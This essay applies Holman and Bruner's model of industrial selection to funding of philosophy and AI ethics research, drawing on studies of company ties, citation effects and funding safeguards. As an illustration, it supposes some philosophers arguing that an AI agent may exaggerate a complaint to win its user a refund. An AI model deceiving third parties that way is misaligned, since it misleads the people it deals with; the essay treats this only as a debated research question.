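*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner 2017) shows how selection alone can lead honest researchers to a false conclusion. Its main case is a group of heart drugs. Most heart attacks begin with an irregular heartbeat, so some cardiologists thought that drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. Bernard Lown at Harvard warned that the drugs might make the problem worse. His group judged them by whether patients died, which took years to find out, while Joel Morganroth judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

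Drug companies paid Morganroth and others who used the quick measure. When one of these researchers, Winkle, found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. The researchers they continued to fund published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and possibly hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth had held the same views before the companies paid for any of the work.

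An invented example shows how this happens. Ten laboratories each test a heart drug on 100 patients. Without the drug, 50% of patients do well. Seven careful laboratories correctly find that only 42% do well with it, while the other three use a quick measure and get 55%. Across all ten, 459 of 1,000 patients do well on the drug, so researchers who pool the results will rightly reject it.

The drug's maker then pays each of the three quick laboratories to treat another 400 patients. The careful laboratories still report 294 successes among 700 patients, but the quick ones now report 825 among 1,500. The total is 1,119 of 2,200, or 50.9%, so the drug looks slightly better than nothing, even though no laboratory has changed its method or misreported a result.

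The effect also influences which methods new researchers learn. If they learn from existing laboratories in proportion to how much research each laboratory does, the chance that a newcomer learns the quick method rises from 30% to 68%.

Now suppose a public agency tries to help by paying for 600 more patients:

| Who pays | Patients in careful laboratories | Patients in quick laboratories | Share doing well on the drug |
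|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody from outside | 700 | 300 | 45.9% |
| The company | 700 | 1,500 | 50.9% |
| The company, and an agency that rewards the most productive | 700 | 2,100 | 51.8% |
| The company, and an agency that ignores company-funded work | 1,120 | 1,680 | 49.8% |

An agency that rewards productivity gives all its money to the quick laboratories, which makes the error worse. If it does not count the patients the company paid for, all ten laboratories look equally productive, so the agency splits its money evenly and the figure returns to just under 50%.

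Holman and Bruner's own model is a computer simulation of 20 researchers. Each has a method that makes a treatment look somewhat better or worse than it is. In each round, the researchers test whichever treatment they think is better, then update their beliefs using their own and their neighbours' results. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement learns a method from someone already there, most often a productive researcher. A drug company gives extra trials to anyone whose method makes its drug look better than it is by more than a set margin. Holman and Bruner made the simulated researchers perfectly rational and indifferent to money, so that unconscious bias couldn't explain the results.

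The more the company spent, the less likely the community was to settle on the better treatment. Public money for the most productive researchers reduced that chance further, as in the example. But if everyone used the same method, the company had nobody to favour and its money did no harm. The company's task is easier in the model than in reality, because the modelled company knows exactly how each method performs, while a real one would have to guess from earlier results.

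### Does the model apply to philosophy?

Holman and Bruner's mechanism requires researchers who differ in method, rewards for productivity, and a funder that can choose whom to pay. Philosophy has all three. Beyermann, in *Bending Pharmaceutical Science*, argues that rules about which drugs may be sold limit industrial selection by limiting the diversity of methods. Philosophy has fewer restrictions on method than medicine does, and no regulator sets rules for how philosophers argue about AI.

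Suppose ten philosophers study whether an AI agent may exaggerate a complaint to get its user a refund. Seven reason from what the agent owes to everyone it deals with and say no, while three reason from loyalty to the user and say yes. A company that sells AI agents then funds those three, and they soon write most of the papers. This imbalance would do less damage than it would in medicine, because philosophers don't settle questions by adding up papers. One good objection, even from somebody without a grant, can defeat an argument that appears in fifty papers.

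The money would have more effect on people who don't follow the arguments closely. An official who wants to know what ethicists think might well count papers, and students will often learn from whoever can afford to hire them. Daily Nous reports that Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good has won US$50.8 million for a project on AI ethics, enough for about 70 of the illustrative joint projects in the first section. The institute's Templeton-funded courses must all be based on virtue ethics. If it takes the same approach to this project, many newcomers to the field could start from virtue ethics.

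Philosophy also has no equivalent of the trial that exposed the heart drugs. In the invented drug example, the bias is the gap between the true figure of 42% and what researchers believe, but nobody can measure how far philosophers are from the truth about refunds. If most of them came to favour loyalty to the user, an outsider would struggle to tell whether they did so because of the money or the arguments.

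The model fits joint work with computer scientists better, because that work produces results people can count. OpenAI, for example, gave far more to Duke University's team than to Seth Lazar and three co-investigators. A language model that predicts people's judgements well will look morally competent by the Duke team's standard, but not necessarily by that of Lazar's group. OpenAI may have thought that Duke had the better project. But if companies kept funding in this pattern, results favourable to language models would become more common without anyone changing their views.

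Funders can also bias a field by influencing which questions it studies. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that industrial selection doesn't require bad methods, since scientists may have focused on different things. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes "industrial distraction", in which real and even important research misleads people by pointing to other causes of a harm. For example, Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or assisted research on how to nudge users away from sharing undesirable content. That research could be correct and still draw attention away from how the platforms work.

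In *When There's No Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues similarly worry that philosophers and other scholars of technology could end up asking how to use self-driving cars accountably instead of whether anyone needs them. They distinguish this from ethics-washing, in which a sponsor uses an ethicist to look good and ignores the advice. In one of their cases, based on a real one, a law professor refuses to advise a surveillance project and later learns that the successful application named her as its ethics adviser. Ethics-washing needn't change anything the ethicist thinks or writes, so a study of publications could miss it.

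### How much does it cost to change a scientist's topic?

The best evidence on whether funding changes what researchers study comes from American medical research. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers (2019) studied competitions in which the National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside US$2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared each competition's topic with scientists' earlier work, looked at who chose to enter, and estimated that a scientist would have to expect about US$4 million before changing their research by 30%, much more than the NIH's common grants provide.

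Scientists mostly entered competitions similar to their past work. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that a competition in the top 1% for similarity to a scientist's past work had roughly 100 times the effect of one at the 80th percentile. The amount of money offered mattered much less.

Myers also compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years. The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), adds that these grants may be worth their extra cost because they seem to attract more productive scientists.

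Changing topic should be cheaper for philosophers than for scientists. A cancer researcher who moves to a new disease may need different equipment and staff, while a philosopher who moves from the ethics of war to the ethics of AI, as Lazar did, mostly needs time to read. The US$4 million figure is therefore a poor guide to philosophy, except perhaps for philosophers with laboratories. Changing fields may still be difficult in other ways. Undark (2025) describes research that found a disadvantage for scientists who move outside their expertise, and a philosopher who applies to an AI programme has to convince reviewers who may never have heard of them.

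Funding should steer people most easily before they have specialised. In an Inside Higher Ed article on Templeton money, the philosopher Jason Stanley worried less about established philosophers than about younger ones, who might feel pressure to choose topics the foundation funds and reach conclusions it would like. Others replied that there was no evidence of Templeton trying to influence its grantees' views. Both could be right, because a doctoral student who sees which topics come with a salary may choose one without the foundation trying to influence them. Myers's results make Stanley's worry about topics more plausible, but they don't show whether funding affects conclusions.

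### Technology companies and the researchers who study them

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could trace the funding of 33 who had published on AI ethics or fairness. Of these, 19 (58%) had received research money or awards directly from a large technology company at some point in their careers. Including past jobs and money for graduate study raises the figure to 32 (97%).

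These numbers show how common the ties are, but little about their effects. The funding of another 16 ethics researchers was unclear, so the share with direct funding could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. Direct funding was also at 58% among AI professors in general (48 of 83), so companies don't seem to have singled out ethicists. Nobody was sampled as a philosopher, and Abdalla and Abdalla didn't compare what funded and unfunded researchers concluded. They acknowledge that they can't prove the companies meant to influence anyone, but they think the incentives distort research regardless.

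*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study that gets closer to measuring effects. It examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals, and searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. About 49% of the articles had at least one such author, but only 20% of all 295 showed a company tie anywhere readers could see.

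Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had any of these ties, and the top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of these articles almost always had a tie. Holman and Bruner's model would predict this pattern, but companies may also just prefer to work with scientists who are already successful.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that articles about why people share misinformation had more company ties than expected by chance, while articles about the dynamics of the platforms themselves had fewer. A company might well prefer research that attributes the problem to its users. But the pattern could come from selection, steering, or some studies' need for company data, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues don't claim to have shown that money changed what anyone studied.

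Company funding may also help researchers get jobs and stay in the field, because company-funded papers tend to be cited more. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022. Of the company-funded papers, 12% had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Better-funded teams may write better papers, or companies may pick the best teams. In either case, a hiring committee that counts citations will tend to favour company-funded researchers.

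### Evidence about AI safety and philosophy

Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how people concerned about existential risk became a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine the community's online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the debates on the forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers at night. Each step makes the next more likely, though nobody pressures the student.

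This describes a culture and doesn't try to measure the money's effect. It would fit a community that donors built or one that formed around an idea and later attracted donors. But the community's independence from universities makes the survival route more important. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that safety researchers built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside academia. A philosopher who works there doesn't need to please a hiring committee, but has no department to return to if the donors withdraw.

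There is much less evidence about philosophy itself. De Cruz (2018) surveyed philosophers of religion about how factors such as upbringing and education had affected their work. Someone could run a similar survey about grants, although philosophers may not notice how grants affect their work. In *Editors' Introduction*, Dreiling and García-Caro (2025) summarise "UnKoch My Philosophy Department", a case study by the philosopher Mich Ciurria on academics who resisted money from the Charles Koch Foundation, which promotes libertarian ideas. Ciurria argues that philosophers should refuse such funding. The case shows that some philosophers felt a donor was limiting them, but it can't show how often this happens.

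The evidence mostly suggests that funding does not strongly influence what philosophers conclude. Safety funders have supported critics such as J. Dmitri Gallow and David Thorstad. But this evidence includes only published criticism, so it cannot show whether philosophers decided against writing other critical papers because of funding.

### Who should choose the questions?

If money affects which questions philosophers study, it matters which questions they ought to study. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher argued that aiming at the truth is not enough to justify a research agenda, because there are endless truths that nobody needs to know. Which truths are significant depends partly on what people care about. Kitcher argued that in a democracy, everyone's concerns should count, not only those of scientists and their funders.

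Kitcher calls research "well-ordered" if its agenda matches what an imagined group, representing the different perspectives in society, would choose. Experts explain to the group what each line of research might deliver. The members listen to each other, revise their preferences, and then agree on how to divide the money. Kitcher preferred this to a vote because most voters don't know what research could achieve or what other people need. The group never has to meet, since he meant it as a standard for judging real arrangements.

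By this standard, the lack of research on what AI agents owe third parties looks like a mistake. Nearly everyone will have to deal with other people's agents, so an informed group would probably fund some research on it. It is harder to say what the group would do about extinction, because much depends on how far its members care about people who don't exist yet and so aren't represented in the group.

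Defenders of academic freedom can reply that nobody knows in advance which research will matter. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes that thousands of researchers pursue ideas no committee has endorsed, and that important findings have come from people working on "the wrong question at the wrong time". Appeals to an ideal group are also easy to abuse, because whoever claims to know what the group would decide gains power over everyone else. For example, the Australian ministers who vetoed humanities grants could have claimed to be protecting the public's priorities.

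*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) compares a field dominated by one network to a monopoly, and recommends that funders support several approaches to important problems. On this view, many rival donors are safer than one agreed agenda. A philosopher of mind whom Longview turns down can still try Templeton. But rival donors help only where their interests differ, and none of the main funders has treated duties to third parties as a separate subject. Rich donors also answer to nobody. Dreiling and García-Caro quote the political theorist Rob Reich, who calls large-scale giving "a plutocratic exercise of power".

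People who value academic freedom disagree about whether it includes the freedom to take money from anyone. *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)* describes a letter in which more than 800 academics asked universities to ban fossil fuel money for climate research. An equivalent ban on AI companies' money for AI ethics would remove the donors with the most to gain from particular answers, but it would also leave philosophers with fewer donors.

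Rival donors seem better at correcting wrong answers, but Kitcher's standard is more useful for finding questions that researchers have missed. A funder could use both by reserving a small part of its budget for questions that affect many people and that no other donor funds. Safety funders already look for neglected problems, although they decide for themselves which ones are important.

### Which safeguards block which route?

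No single safeguard blocks all four routes:

| Safeguard | Selection | Steering | Framing | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | No | No | Partly | No |
| Unrestricted gifts | No | Mostly | Partly | While they last |
| Mixed funding | If the funders' interests differ | Partly | Partly | Mostly |
| Lotteries | Mostly | If open to any topic | No | Partly |
| Prizes for critics | No | Partly | Partly | No |

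Disclosure helps readers allow for a funder's influence on framing, but researchers don't always disclose their ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found company ties in 42% of the articles whose authors had declared no competing interests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that an article on AI policy didn't disclose the industry affiliations of five of its seventeen authors. Disclosure may be worse in philosophy, since Daily Nous' *Private Money in Political Philosophy* suggests that philosophers have no shared norms about naming their funders.

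Even perfect disclosure wouldn't stop selection. In the drug example, the pooled figure would have been the same even if all ten laboratories had published their accounts. But the agency that corrected the problem had to know which patients the company had paid for, so disclosure makes a better remedy possible. Dreiling and García-Caro also want universities to publish the terms of gifts and let academics review donations that affect teaching or research.

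Unrestricted gifts let researchers choose their topics, but the donor still picks the recipient, and the gifts protect researchers' independence less as renewal approaches. Vague conditions can also preserve a donor's influence. According to Dreiling and García-Caro, the Koch foundation moved from placing donors on hiring committees to writing loose clauses about "mission alignment", which let it keep some leverage while attracting less criticism.

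Mixed funding protects careers best. The MINT Lab, for instance, could lose OpenAI's support with little effect. But Holman and Bruner's results suggest that a second funder that rewards past success can strengthen the first funder's influence. The Australian Research Council, for example, gives credit for a record that a philosopher may have built with a donor's money, although it also considers what opportunities applicants have had, which should reduce this effect.

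**Lotteries** usually start with a quality check, then the funder draws winners at random from the applications that pass. If the agency in the drug example had drawn three of the ten laboratories and paid each to treat 200 more patients, the pooled figure would have stayed below 50% about 82% of the time. Excellent projects can lose to merely good ones in a lottery, but this matters little when scores are close, as with the adventurous and safe projects in the research council example. A lottery would have given the adventurous project an even chance. Lotteries can't help people who never apply, or topics that the call leaves out.

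**Prizes for critics** pay for conclusions that a funder might not want to hear. According to *Announcing a contest*, the organisers of an essay contest on effective altruism set aside US$100,000 in 2022 for criticism of the movement, and offered up to US$100,000 more for anything likely to change its course significantly. *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* welcomed the money but objected that the contest mostly took the movement's core assumptions for granted. Prizes are also paid after the work is finished, so they favour critics who already have a salary.
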